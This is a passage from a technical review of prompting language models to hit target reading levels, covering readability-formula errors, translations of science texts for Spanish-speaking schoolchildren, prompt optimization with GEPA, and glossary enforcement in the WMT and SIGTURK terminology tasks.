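Gemini writes out long reasoning before it answers, so a single attempt was expensive, and the loop lowered its cost per match. For Aya, the loop multiplied the cost per match by six. All three phases together cost only about $30 for GPT-4o and $37 for Gemini, or two to three cents per translation.

### A fraction upside down

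All these counts depend on the formula, and there is a problem with it. José Fernández Huerta published it in 1959 for samples of 100 words. Walsh and colleagues print the equivalent for texts of any length:

score = 206.84 − 60 × (syllables ÷ words) − 102 × (sentences ÷ words)

In this version, splitting a long sentence in two makes a text score as harder. Law (2011), in *Error in the Fernandez Huerta Readability Formula*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, pointed out that this makes no sense. The Flesch formula subtracts words per sentence, so Law concluded that Fernández Huerta had turned the fraction upside down by mistake. With the fraction the right way up, the formula is:

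score = 206.84 − 60 × (syllables ÷ words) − 1.02 × (words ÷ sentences)

The table applies both versions to a text of 100 words and 190 syllables.

| Sentences | Words per sentence | Score as printed | Score as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 87.74 | 72.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 82.64 | 82.64 |
| 20 | 5 | 72.44 | 87.74 |

The versions agree at ten words per sentence, which may be why the mistake went unnoticed. At 20 words per sentence they differ by 15 points, more than the width of most grade bands. Both versions are in use. *Legibilidad de las páginas web sobre salud dirigidas a pacientes* (Blanco Pérez and Gutiérrez Couto, 2002) scored 112 Spanish health pages with the uncorrected version, while the software library textacy multiplies 1.02 by the average sentence length, as Law proposed.

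It isn't clear which version of the formula produced the match counts. One translation, Aya's text about electromagnets, can be checked by hand. It has 37 words, 62 syllables and three sentences, so it scores 93.72 with the corrected version and 98.03 with the printed one. The team reports 93.72, but says it computed the scores in that comparison "with a single consistent formula", which doesn't establish which version the retry loop used. The text also misses its target of 100 with either version, although the teachers were meant to review only translations that matched their targets.

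The scores from the first phase look more like the printed version. With no grade in the prompt, all three models produced translations that scored between about 82 and 99, whatever the level of the English. That would put high-school physics at fourth- or fifth-grade level. Real Spanish schoolbooks are harder to read. In *Validación de la Escala INFLESZ para evaluar la legibilidad de los textos*, Barrio-Cantalejo, Simón-Lorda and colleagues (2008) tested 75 of them with a related formula that gives scores about four points lower, and most of the secondary-school books scored between 50 and 70.

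Translation doesn't normally simplify a text that much either. In *ComplexityMT*, Imperial, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five systems, including GPT-5.4 and Google Translate, translate 515 graded documents into another language and back without asking for any level. According to an automatic classifier, the return translation was on average only 0.16 to 0.31 of a CEFR level easier than the outward one. They didn't test Spanish, but a drop from high school to fifth grade would be far larger. A simpler explanation is that the printed formula removes most of the penalty for long sentences, so ordinary science prose with 20-word sentences gains 15 points.

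If the retry loop also used the printed version, rescoring would probably reduce the third-phase counts the most, because the loop accepted only translations that scored in the target band. The advice to shorten sentences would also have lowered scores instead of raising them. The comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages, since all three models were presumably scored the same way.

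### Why second and third grade were hardest

Translations matched the requested grade level most often for grades 5 to 8. With a single attempt, the models rarely reached grades 2 and 3 and did poorly at grades 11 and 12. Retrying improved results for every grade, but grades 2 and 3 remained the hardest.

Arithmetic explains much of this. At ten words per sentence, where both versions of the formula agree, a text scores above 100 only if its words average about 1.6 syllables or fewer, or about 16 syllables per sentence. The Spanish word for electromagnets, "electroimanes", has five, which leaves 11 for the other nine words. A story about a cat can be written with words that short, but a science passage needs technical terms like this one.

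The target may also be unrealistic. The easiest of the 75 schoolbooks that Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues measured, a first-grade religion book, scored 96.58, which is roughly 100 on the Fernández-Huerta scale. Two second-grade books on science and social studies scored 70.03 and 88.82. A translation as easy to read as these two books would fail the test for second grade. Anyone who sets a numeric target should first score a few books that children of that age use.

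### The magical magnets

According to the English passage, electromagnets are often more useful than permanent magnets. A user can switch them on and off with the current, and strengthen them with more current or more coils of wire. Its examples of everyday uses include doorbells and electric guitars. For a target of second to third grade, Aya and the retry loop produced three sentences about "los imanes mágicos" (the magical magnets). In this version, the magnets turn on and off with a simple change, can be very strong, and are in door alarms and toy trains.

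One of the teachers commented, "Terrible translation, the vocabulary is too simple for students." The translation leaves out the electric current, the coils and the comparison with permanent magnets. A child would learn that the magnets are strong but not why, because the only explanation given is magic.

Two other translations by Aya, each made in a single attempt, kept more of the science. Both used "imanes eléctricos" (electric magnets), which isn't the standard term but is recognisable.

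| Version | Score | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 93.72 | −6 |
| Original prompt, one attempt | 57.31 | −43 |
| Optimized prompt, one attempt | 46.14 | −54 |

The worst translation has by far the best score. Walsh and colleagues suggest that the loop's two aims, an easy score and correct terminology, sometimes conflict because scientific words tend to be long. They propose removing the scientific terms before computing the score. When they tried this on the version from the optimized prompt, its score rose from 46.14 to 66.44, and to 71.67 when they also removed "motores" and "guitarras eléctricas". Even 71.67 is sixth-grade level, so the sentences around the terms were also too hard.

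In this passage, however, the conflict is smaller than it looks. Replacing "imanes mágicos" with the correct word "electroimanes" would have lowered the score only from 93.7 to 92.9, because one five-syllable word takes the place of two three-syllable ones. A short text can even keep the main idea and score higher than the magical magnets:

> Un electroimán es un imán que se enciende y se apaga. La corriente pasa por un hilo de metal. Con más corriente, el imán es más fuerte.

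In English, the text reads, "An electromagnet is a magnet that turns on and off. The current passes through a metal wire. With more current, the magnet is stronger." The Spanish has 27 words and 44 syllables, and it scores 99.9. It leaves out the everyday uses, and a teacher would still have to explain "corriente", but it shows that the formula didn't force Aya to write about magic. Nothing in the loop checked the meaning, so a false simplification counted as much as a good one.

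### Two teachers who often disagreed

A primary teacher and a secondary teacher, both science specialists working near the Mexican border, reviewed the translations from the retry loop. They saw 98 of the 125 passages. Most of the others were left out because they lacked a match from all three models at the same grade, so the sample leans towards passages that are easy to translate.

The teachers ranked the three translations of each passage. Their agreement was 0.365 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They chose the same worst translation for 68% of the passages they had both ranked, but the same best one for only 37%, close to the 33% expected by chance. The rankings are therefore some evidence of which model did badly, but very little evidence of which did best. Both teachers ranked Aya worst for 22 passages, GPT-4o for 18 and Gemini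 for 15. They also agreed that Aya was best for ten passages and GPT-4o for six.

The teachers also rated, from 1 to 4, how well each translation preserved what the passage was supposed to teach under the American science standards. They again differed in strictness (kappa 0.305). The stricter teacher gave the lowest mark in 80 of 246 ratings and never gave a 4, while the other gave the lowest mark in 21 of 327. So even among translations that had officially reached their target grade, one experienced teacher thought about a third had lost the content. A school using such translations would need more than two reviewers, who would have to agree beforehand on what content a version for second-graders may leave out.

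### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

The team then used the teachers' comments to improve the prompt with a method called GEPA (Genetic-Pareto). Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *GEPA* as an alternative to further training that leaves the model's weights unchanged. GEPA starts by running a simple prompt on a few examples. A second model uses the outputs, scores and any written feedback to identify what went wrong and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, it joins a pool of candidates, and the process repeats.

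GEPA chooses which prompt to build on from all those that achieve the top score on at least one example, rather than always using the one with the best average. It first drops any prompt that another matches on some examples and beats on the rest. One prompt may be good at keeping technical terms and another at writing short sentences, and this method avoids discarding either too early. On six tasks, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA beat a common reinforcement learning method by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. The tasks included question answering and mathematics, but not translation.

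Walsh and colleagues used GEPA to optimize the prompt for Aya, the weakest of their models, using 76 passages with the teachers' ratings and comments. A larger open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, rewrote the prompt. After 14 rounds, which took 14 minutes, the chosen prompt had grown from 642 to 2,720 characters. One of its new rules banned any text besides the translation, because a teacher had complained about openings like "Here is the translation of the passage".

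For the test, Aya translated 30 passages with the old and the new prompt, and the same two teachers compared the results without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the new prompt for preserving the content in 28 of 45 judgements (62%) and for the fluency of the Spanish in 29 of 52 (56%). Neither result is statistically significant (p = 0.10 and p = 0.41). These figures also count both teachers' votes on the same passage as separate evidence. Both teachers preferred the same version for content on 13 passages, and eight of those versions came from the new prompt.

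That is a weak but encouraging result for a quarter of an hour of computing. Some of the gain may come from the ban on introductory remarks, which anyone could add to a prompt by hand. The test didn't measure whether the translations were easier to read. In the electromagnet example, the optimized prompt moved the score further from its target, which isn't surprising, since the teachers had complained about lost content and oversimplified terms. GEPA optimizes prompts according to the feedback and scores it receives, so a prompt for seven-year-olds would need feedback on difficulty as well.

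### An earlier method: one hard word at a time

In *Simplifying Translations for Children*, Oshika, Morishita and colleagues (2024) worked on single words rather than scoring a whole text. They used lists of each word's age of acquisition, the average age at which people learn it. This is 11.24 years for "denote" and below ten for "describe".

Their system translated from Japanese into English for a reader aged ten. It marked the word in the translation with the highest age of acquisition, then gave the Japanese sentence and the marked translation to a small, specially trained model to rewrite. The system repeated this step up to five times if any word was still above the age limit. Of 8,289 test sentences, 85% met the limit after one round and 97% after five. When GPT-3.5 was prompted to use only words that ten-year-olds understand, 66% of its translations met the limit.

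The system sometimes brought back difficult words it had already replaced. In one sentence it replaced "foreigners" with "foreign people", but left "origins", which was also too hard. The next attempt brought "foreigners" back. The model had no record of its earlier attempts, and Oshika and colleagues suggest giving it one.

After five rounds, the average Flesch-Kincaid grade had dropped only from 9.26 to 8.64, because the sentences stayed about as long. The method is now mainly of historical interest, since current models can rewrite a whole passage at once. A word list is still useful for checking, and a school could exempt the terms a lesson is meant to teach.

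### Translate first or simplify first

Translating for a young reader involves both translation and simplification. In *Translate or Simplify First*, Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of combining these tasks between English and French. One was a direct request for a simplified text in the other language. The other four specified translation and simplification as separate steps, in either order, within one prompt or across two. The team tested nine models on sentences from Wikipedia and medical texts, and gave detailed results for five of the models.

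Translating first and then simplifying gave the most readable text in 23 of 25 combinations of model and text collection, and the direct prompt gave the least readable in 18. On one medical collection, GPT-4o-mini's sentences averaged 29.7 words with the direct prompt and 22.1 with a single prompt to translate and then simplify. The order probably matters because translating after simplifying can bring difficult wording back. *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this, since simplifying English sentences before translation made the Russian versions easier by less than one point on a Flesch scale.

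The direct prompt's outputs stayed closer to the original than those of the two-step methods. Five French-speaking students rated how much information each GPT-3.5 output had lost, from 1 to 5. The direct prompt scored between 1.02 and 1.20, while the two-step methods scored as high as 1.74. An error count on 100 outputs per method, also from GPT-3.5, gave a different result.

| Method | Added information | Not simplified | Meaning reversed | Error carried over | Total |
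|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| Translate, then simplify, one prompt | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Simplify, then translate, one prompt | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Translate, then simplify, two prompts | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Simplify, then translate, two prompts | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

For this count, the team compared the outputs with a reference answer that was itself simplified, so some of the "added information" may be detail from the original that the reference answer had left out. The few reversals of meaning are more worrying. In one, the output from the direct prompt changed pneumonia to a urinary tract infection.

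Errors carried over from the first step to the second only when the steps used two separate prompts, because the second prompt didn't include the original text. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, adding the original to the second prompt didn't help, and the model repeated all seven errors from the intermediate text. It apparently relied on that text more than on the original.

None of these prompts named a reader or a grade, so the experiment doesn't show which method would work best for a third-grader. For a school text, a sensible starting point is a single prompt that asks for a full translation and then a simplified version. If the model prints both, a teacher who reads Spanish can compare them and see that the simplified version leaves out the electric current.

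## Setting a reading level for generated text

A translation takes most of its content from the source text. When a model instead writes something new, such as an explanation of asthma for a school website, the prompt has to set both the content and the difficulty. An easy text is simpler to produce this way because the model can leave out a hard idea altogether, but omissions are harder to notice because there is no original to compare it with.

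People usually ask for a level in one of five ways.

| Way of asking | Example | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Named reader | Explain asthma to a first grader. | How well such a child reads and what the child knows |
| Age | Explain asthma to a child aged six. | The same, for an age that may span two school years |
| Grade number | Explain asthma at a first-grade reading level. | What text at that grade looks like |
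| CEFR band | Explain asthma in English at level A2. | Which words and grammar belong to the band |
| Explicit limits | Use at most ten words per sentence. | Whether the result suits anyone in particular |

Prompts used in practice often combine a reader's age or a proficiency level with other instructions, such as a word count. *ELLA* (2026) describes a storytelling robot for which GPT-5 writes 200-word stories for ages four to six, with short sentences, simple words and a warm tone. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, a trial in emergency eye care, GPT-5 wrote discharge notes in Croatian, aiming for level B1 and 130 to 150 words. It isn't clear that a label like "A1" works better than a plain word like "beginner". According to *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025), that depends on how much a model learned about the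 CEFR in training.

### Right direction, wrong level

Suppose someone asks a model for explanations at grades 2, 5 and 8 and gets texts that score 7, 8 and 9. The instruction moved the reading level in the right direction, but every text is harder than requested. That may be enough for an editor who only wants something easier than the last draft, but not for a publisher who has promised a text for second graders.

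In experiments from 2023, models mostly achieved the first kind of success but not the second. Amin, Mayes and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Google Bard, and Microsoft Bing to Improve Health Literacy*, asked four chatbots to explain up to 288 childhood conditions. They compared prompts that named a reader with prompts that gave a grade number, and scored the output by averaging four readability formulas. The table gives the median school grade of the output.

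| Prompt | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 | Bing | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a first grader | 7.3 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| At a first-grade reading level | 7.1 | 6.1 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| To a twelfth grader | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| At a twelfth-grade reading level | 12.1 | 16.0 | 11.1 | 9.8 |

Requests for first-grade text produced text at about grade 6 to 10. Only for ChatGPT-4 did it matter whether the prompt named a reader or a reading level. Its output rose by 5.7 grades between the first-grade and twelfth-grade requests when the prompt named a reader, and by 9.9 grades when it named a reading level. Naming a reading level also made the twelfth-grade texts too difficult, at the level of a final-year university student.

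Farajidizaji, Raina and Gales (2023), in *Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?*, had ChatGPT rewrite each of 4,724 passages at eight readability levels. The rank correlation between the requested and measured levels averaged 87.5%, where 100% means the two orders match exactly. Yet only 23.1% of the rewrites fell in the requested band, compared with 12.5% for returning the source passage unchanged all eight times.

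The difficulty of the source also carried over. For the easiest target, a score of 95 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, the line that best fits the results is:

score of the rewrite = 0.36 × score of the source + 50.3

With the same request, a hard passage that scored 20 therefore came out at about 58 on average, and an easy one that scored 80 came out at about 79. Something similar may happen when a writer pastes a technical data sheet into a prompt and asks for a children's text based on it.

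In *Know Your Audience*, Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) asked four models 100 science questions and specified an age, a school grade or a difficulty. On average, only about 15% of the answers scored in the target range. ChatGPT's answers for children and for adults had the same average Reading Ease, 17.01. But a small classifier trained on the models' answers could tell the two sets of answers apart almost perfectly, so they differed in ways the formula doesn't measure.

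### How often newer models move the right way

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested direction with much stronger models, though newer ones have since replaced these too. They gave each model 98 scientific questions, each with a report that answered it, and asked in a single prompt for five versions, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. In a second run, the readers were a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert.

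The three measures of complexity were jargon (the share of words not on the Dale-Chall list of familiar words), information (the number of separate facts, as extracted by GPT-4.1) and length (the number of characters). Most participants in a small user study wanted less of these features when they asked for a simpler answer.

The table shows how often jargon increased from one version to the next, as a percentage of the questions.

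| Step | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College student to junior PhD | 94.9 | 87.8 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Junior to senior PhD | 54.1 | 57.1 | 83.7 | 88.8 |
| Senior PhD to postdoc | 55.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 | 77.6 |
| Postdoc to senior researcher | 27.6 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 76.5 |
| **All four steps** | 5.1 | 13.3 | 32.7 | 45.9 |
| Child to teenager | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
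| Teenager to college student | 95.9 | 75.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| College to graduate student | 63.3 | 65.3 | 79.6 | 88.8 |
| Graduate student to expert | 36.7 | 69.4 | 78.6 | 92.9 |
| **All four steps** | 18.4 | 26.5 | 60.2 | 79.6 |

The abstract reports that the best model moved complexity the right way only 46% of the time. This is the share of questions for which jargon rose at all four steps, and the same model got each single step right at least 76% of the time. Panigrahi and August call a similar four-step result of 51% close to chance, but chance is 50% only for a single step. Five texts arranged at random would be in the correct order about once in 120 tries.

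The models almost never got jargon wrong between the child and teenager levels, which is the comparison that matters for anyone writing for children. Most of the failures were between academic readers, where the correct answer isn't obvious. A senior researcher may not want more jargon than a postdoc, and GPT-5.1 used less for the senior researcher in over 70% of cases. Labels that are far apart give the model a clearer request. In the user study, 10 of the 16 participants also wanted the five levels to be more distinct.

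The other measures were less informative. With the academic labels, the number of facts rose at 57% to 84% of single steps, depending on the model and the step. With the labels from child to expert, the range was 71% to 93%. Length rose at more than 80% of steps in every case, but longer text isn't necessarily harder. In one example, Claude's text got longer because it explained a term in simple language, though it contained less jargon and less information.

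Letting Claude reason before it answered made its jargon more consistent but its information less consistent. With the child-to-expert labels, the share of questions with all four steps right rose from 60.2% to 79.6% for jargon and fell from 45.9% to 40.8% for information.

### How far they land from a stated level

Models did less well in a test of exact levels. In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) told several models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rewrite Wikipedia articles so that every word except names was at or below a given level. They then looked up the content words in graded vocabulary lists.

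At A1, the easiest English level, 20.2% of the content words in the original articles were easy enough for a beginner. In the models' rewrites, the share rose to 42.6% on average and 45.1% for GPT-5.2, so more than half of the content words were still too hard. In Korean, the share at the easiest level rose only from 19.5% to 29.8%.

The task was hard. The prompt told the models not to shorten or omit anything, Wikipedia's best articles are dense, and the models ran without written-out reasoning. Any word missing from the lists also counted as too hard. A model that writes a beginner's text from scratch should do better because it can choose an easier subject. Still, the results show that even an explicit limit on every word doesn't guarantee the requested reading level.

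Examples seem to help more than descriptions. In *Retcon*, Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had an old Gemini model play an English teacher who answers a student at a requested CEFR level. Every prompt included a short explanation of the scale. The table converts the errors they reported into CEFR levels, so an error of 1 is the distance from A1 to A2.

| Prompt | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Level only | 1.27 |
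| Level and example conversations | 0.81 |
| Retcon, no example conversations | 0.91 |
| Retcon and example conversations | 0.74 |

Retcon turns the conversation itself into a set of examples. Software measures the level of each earlier turn and inserts that level before it, giving the model examples of what a reply at B1 looks like. The remaining error is hard to interpret because the classifier that measured the levels was off by as much as 0.6 of a level. The examples from Kogan and colleagues demonstrated the level the model had to match, whereas those in the Melbourne translation experiments were chosen for similar meaning. A publisher could do the same as Kogan and colleagues by pasting in two or three texts that the intended readers already manage well.

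Asking for a specific school grade has given uneven results in patient leaflets. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of published tests, counts how often a rewritten leaflet reached the requested grade. GPT-4 succeeded in two of seven attempts at fifth grade, eight of twelve at sixth grade and two of six at eighth grade. There were too few attempts to show which grades are hardest.

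### Five prompts for an Arabic essay

If naming a reading level isn't enough, the prompt can spell out what the level means. Rabih, Qwaider and Briscoe (2026) did this in five stages in *Can LLMs Control Readability?*. They asked GPT-4o, since superseded, for Arabic essays on topics such as "Describe your favorite day".

To score the results, they built a profile of each CEFR level from about 3,400 graded essays. Each profile averages more than 40 features, such as words per sentence, number of verbs and how deeply clauses are nested. The first score in the table is the cosine similarity between the profiles of the generated and the reference essays, where 1 means the same pattern, 0 no relation and −1 the opposite pattern. The second score is based on the same comparison for difficulty alone, on a 19-level Arabic scale.

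| What the prompt states | All features | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| CEFR level | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Level and sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Level and words to include | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Level, words and sentence structure | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Naming the level made by far the largest difference. Instructions on sentence structure improved the match further, and lists of words made it worse. According to the abstract, the score of 0.91 came from vocabulary constraints, but in the paper's results it came from the prompt without them. Rabih and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o built its sentences around the required words and so lost the natural structure of the level. A list of required words also doesn't stop the model from using harder words alongside them.

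The score of 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the structural targets in the prompt came from the same profiles that Rabih and colleagues used for scoring. It mainly shows that GPT-4o can follow such targets. About 94% of the reference essays were synthetic. The profiles also describe how learners at each level write, and most people can read harder texts than they can write.

The difficulty match is a cosine similarity, so it measures the direction of a model's adjustments but not their size. A model that made only half the necessary adjustment at every level would still score a perfect 1. The reference essays average 10.90 on the difficulty scale over the six levels, and those at A1 average 7.61, which is 3.29 lower. This model's A1 essays would average 9.26, the same as the reference essays at A2.

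The same property may make the results for B1 look worse than they are. With only the level in the prompt, the match at B1 was −0.22, which Rabih and colleagues attribute to the essays drifting towards B2. But B1 is close to the average of all levels on many features, so a small drift can reverse the sign. For example, the B1 reference essays average 180 words, and the average over the six levels is 193. An essay of 200 words is only slightly too long for B1, but it is above the overall average instead of below it.

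### Asking people which level they see

In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 explain each of 400 questions, such as "Why do countries have flags?", for people with an elementary school, high school or graduate school education. For each explanation, three human raters who didn't know the intended level chose the level it seemed to suit, and the majority choice counted.

Raters chose the intended level for about 50% of the explanations, where guessing would give 33%. For 40 of the questions, the team also collected explanations from websites, and raters chose the intended level for 79% of these. Raters thought most of GPT-4's explanations were for high school. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may do better.

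Readability formulas give similar results. The table shows averages for GPT-4 over all 13,392 questions in the collection. Uncommon words are those outside the 2,000 most common in English.

| Intended reader | Reading Ease | Words per sentence | Uncommon words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 53.8 | 18.4 | 43% |
| High school | 45.5 | 19.2 | 49% |
| Graduate school | 34.7 | 20.0 | 55% |

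The averages are in the right order, but a score between 50 and 60 corresponds to grades 10 to 12, and one between 30 and 50 to college. Even the typical explanation for elementary students was far too hard by this measure. GPT-4 replaced some of the difficult words but barely shortened its sentences.

The scores within each level also vary by about 14 points, more than the 8-point gap between elementary and high school. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random high-school explanation will score as easier than a random elementary one about a third of the time. It is therefore hard to tell from one text's score which reader GPT-4 was writing for.

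Some of the mismatch came from the questions. Explanations that raters judged simpler than intended tended to answer questions like those on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". GPT-4's training data probably included many simple answers to such questions, regardless of who was asking. The team had also told GPT-4 to leave out ornamental words, because its elementary explanations often mentioned details such as playing in the park. Without that instruction, raters might have recognised more of the texts written for young readers.

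### Why an easy score can miss the reader

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues asked adults with different educational backgrounds whether an explanation told them something new and whether it connected to something they already knew, and counted it as informative only if it did both. Averaged over all backgrounds, explanations from websites were about 20% more informative than GPT-4's, in relative terms. For people with a physics degree, GPT-4's explanation at the intended level was informative for only 19% of the questions.

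Their example is the colour of the sky. A high-school student who reads that sunlight sometimes hits little bits of air and scatters may learn nothing new. A version that mentions the "solar zenith angle" without defining it is new but useless to the student, who can't connect it to anything. Counting syllables would not show why either version fails.

In ordinary texts, long words and sentences tend to go with unfamiliar ideas, and readability formulas depend on that link. The link may not hold when a model is told to use short words, because the model can use a short technical term, skip a step in the explanation or remove the idea that made the text worth reading.

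Asking another model to judge a text's reading level is usually better than using a traditional readability formula. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) compared the two methods on five datasets and found that LLM judges agreed more closely with human ratings. Their best correlation with those ratings was 0.73, so they also misjudge many texts.

### Two prompts for a helmet box

Suppose a company needs a text for the box of a children's bicycle helmet. One prompt names the reader:

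> Write the text for the box of a bicycle helmet. The reader is an eight-year-old who is getting their first helmet and doesn't know how helmets work.

The other prompt states limits:

> Write the text for the box of a bicycle helmet in 50 to 70 words. Use at most ten words per sentence and no word with more than two syllables, except "bicycle". Say that the helmet fits heads from 50 to 54 cm and that the owner must replace it after a crash.

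Here are two invented sentences that could come from these prompts, with their Flesch-Kincaid grades.

| Prompt | Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named reader | If you fall off your bike and bang your head, the foam squashes so that your head doesn't have to take the whole bump. | 24 | 26 | 6.6 |
| Limits | The inner foam will deform to absorb the load. | 9 | 12 | 3.7 |

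The second sentence meets every limit and scores close to third grade, which is about right for an eight-year-old. But many children of that age won't know "deform" or "absorb", and "load" is an odd word for a blow to the head. The first sentence scores three grades too high, although a child could follow it easily if a parent read it aloud.

Each prompt controls what the other leaves open.

| | Named reader | Limits |
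|---|---|---|
| Word and sentence length | Probably shorter, by an unknown amount | Stated, and a script can check them |
| Required facts | The model chooses | Stated, and an editor can check them |
| Assumed knowledge | Suited to a beginner | Not controlled |
| Examples and tone | Likely to suit a child | Not controlled |

If the company could use only one of the two prompts, the one with limits would be the safer choice for this box. A missing size or crash warning could lead to an injury, while a dull sentence only makes the text less appealing. An advertisement for the same helmet contains no such facts, so the prompt that names a reader would probably produce better text there.

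The company can combine the two approaches, however. It can describe the child first and then give the limits, leaving out any it doesn't need, since the Arabic experiment suggests that extra requirements can interfere with each other. A good answer to the combined prompt might be "If you fall, the foam gets squashed. Then your head takes less of the bump." Those sentences have seven and eight words, all of one syllable, and the child still learns what the foam is for.

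## Fixing terminology and house style

The company that sells the bicycle helmet has probably also decided what to call each part. If the same part is called "foam" on the box and "liner" in the manual, a parent told to check the liner for cracks may not know where to look. An audience instruction doesn't fix these terms, so the model may use different ones each time. Many businesses therefore keep a glossary, which lists terms with their approved translations, and a style guide, which sets rules for things like tone, units and product names.

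There are four common ways to give a model this material.

| Method | Advantage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Whole glossary in the prompt | Simple, with no search that could miss an entry | Irrelevant entries cost tokens and may distract the model |
| Only the relevant entries | Short prompt | The search misses an entry or finds the wrong one |
| Style guide condensed into a system prompt | Covers every text | Rules get lost on the way, or the model ignores them |
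| Second pass that edits a first translation | The model can concentrate on the terms | The edit damages a sentence that was fine |

The second method, retrieval, is common in commercial tools. Before each request, software looks up which glossary terms occur in the source text and adds only those to the prompt. Smartling, which sells translation software, also retrieves earlier approved translations and the style rules for the target language. It warns on its help page that contradictory or poor entries lead to poor translations. A search that only matches the word can also retrieve the wrong translation of an ambiguous term, such as "field", which needs one translation in physics and another in farming.

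### The WMT 2025 terminology task

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition on how well systems use a given list of terms. In 2025, one track used single sentences, translated from English into German, Spanish and Russian, and another used whole documents. Teams translated the texts with no dictionary, with a dictionary of the technical terms, and with one of words picked at random from the same texts. The random words are a control, because if they help as much as the technical terms, the benefit isn't specific to terminology.

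The organizers scored overall quality and term accuracy separately. They measured overall quality with automatic metrics such as BLEU and chrF, which compares short sequences of characters with a reference translation. They measured term accuracy with a success rate, the share of dictionary terms whose listed translation appears in the output.

A dictionary helped most where the underlying translation was already good, which is why the organizers' findings paper has the subtitle "Terminology is Useful Especially for Good MTs". WMT (2026) also reports, in its call for the next competition, that systems handled terms almost perfectly in single sentences but much less well in documents, and had difficulty combining accurate terms with good overall quality.

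### What DuTerm shows about strict enforcement

DuTerm, one of the 2025 entries, used the second-pass method (Jaswal, 2025, *It Takes Two*). A conventional translation model, trained further on sentences with marked terms, wrote a first draft. GPT-4o then edited the draft, using a prompt that also contained the English sentence and the required terms.

| Language | Dictionary | BLEU | Technical terms correct | Random words correct |
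|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | None | 38.24 | 43% | 69% |
| German | Technical terms | 48.06 | 98% | 73% |
| German | Random words | 43.77 | 48% | 99% |
| Spanish | None | 45.98 | 47% | 73% |
| Spanish | Technical terms | 58.51 | 99% | 78% |
| Spanish | Random words | 53.28 | 49% | 98% |
| Russian | None | 27.88 | 39% | 69% |
| Russian | Technical terms | 35.80 | 98% | 72% |
| Russian | Random words | 32.25 | 42% | 99% |

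In Jaswal's experiment, enforcing the technical terms gave the best BLEU and chrF scores in all three languages. These scores don't support Jaswal's conclusion that letting the language model handle terms flexibly often gives better translations than strict enforcement. Jaswal also didn't test a condition in which GPT-4o received the dictionary but could depart from it. When GPT-4o had no dictionary, the prompt only told it to be careful with technical terms.

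Enforcement may also improve a translation less than the scores suggest. Enforcing random words produced more than half the BLEU gain that enforcing technical terms did, possibly because the dictionaries revealed wording from the reference translation. Human readers might have judged the sentences differently, but Jaswal reports no human ratings. The results also omit the first version's scores, so readers can't tell how much the second pass added.

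Without a dictionary, DuTerm used the listed translation for about 70% of the random words but for fewer than half of the technical terms. A glossary is therefore most useful for specialised terms, and a company can leave out ordinary words that the model already translates the way the company wants.

### Ignored terms and wrong endings

In many languages, a glossary term has to change form to fit the grammar of a sentence. The test data for the 2026 WMT competition gives the Polish for "camshaft" as "wał rozrządu", but this becomes "wale rozrządu" when something happens in the camshaft and "wału rozrządu" when something is done with it. A simple search for the dictionary form would mark both correct sentences as failures, and would pass a system that pasted in the dictionary form and broke the grammar. In 2026, WMT added a score for whether terms are grammatical in context, along with Polish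 and Basque.

A separate competition covered Turkish, which attaches long chains of endings to its nouns. In *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, Gebeşce, Safa and colleagues (2026) gave models scientific sentences in English and Turkish, with the wrongly translated terms marked and usually a hint from an expert. The hint might be only the base form, in which case the model had to add the endings. For example, "motor" has to become "motorlarda" to mean "in motors".

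The best models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced exactly the expected term in 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 60%. The human score shows how strict the measure is. But the models' most common mistake was keeping the familiar term even though the prompt contained the expert's choice, not getting word endings wrong.

In another part of the competition, systems had to correct the terms in a finished translation using a terminology database.

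| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained further for this task | 70.27 |
| Llama 4 Scout, all sentences of a paragraph together | 69.42 |
| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 64.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout, plain prompt | 62.59 |
| Llama 4 Scout, step-by-step reasoning | 58.27 |
| Retrieved terms as hard constraints | 36.38 |

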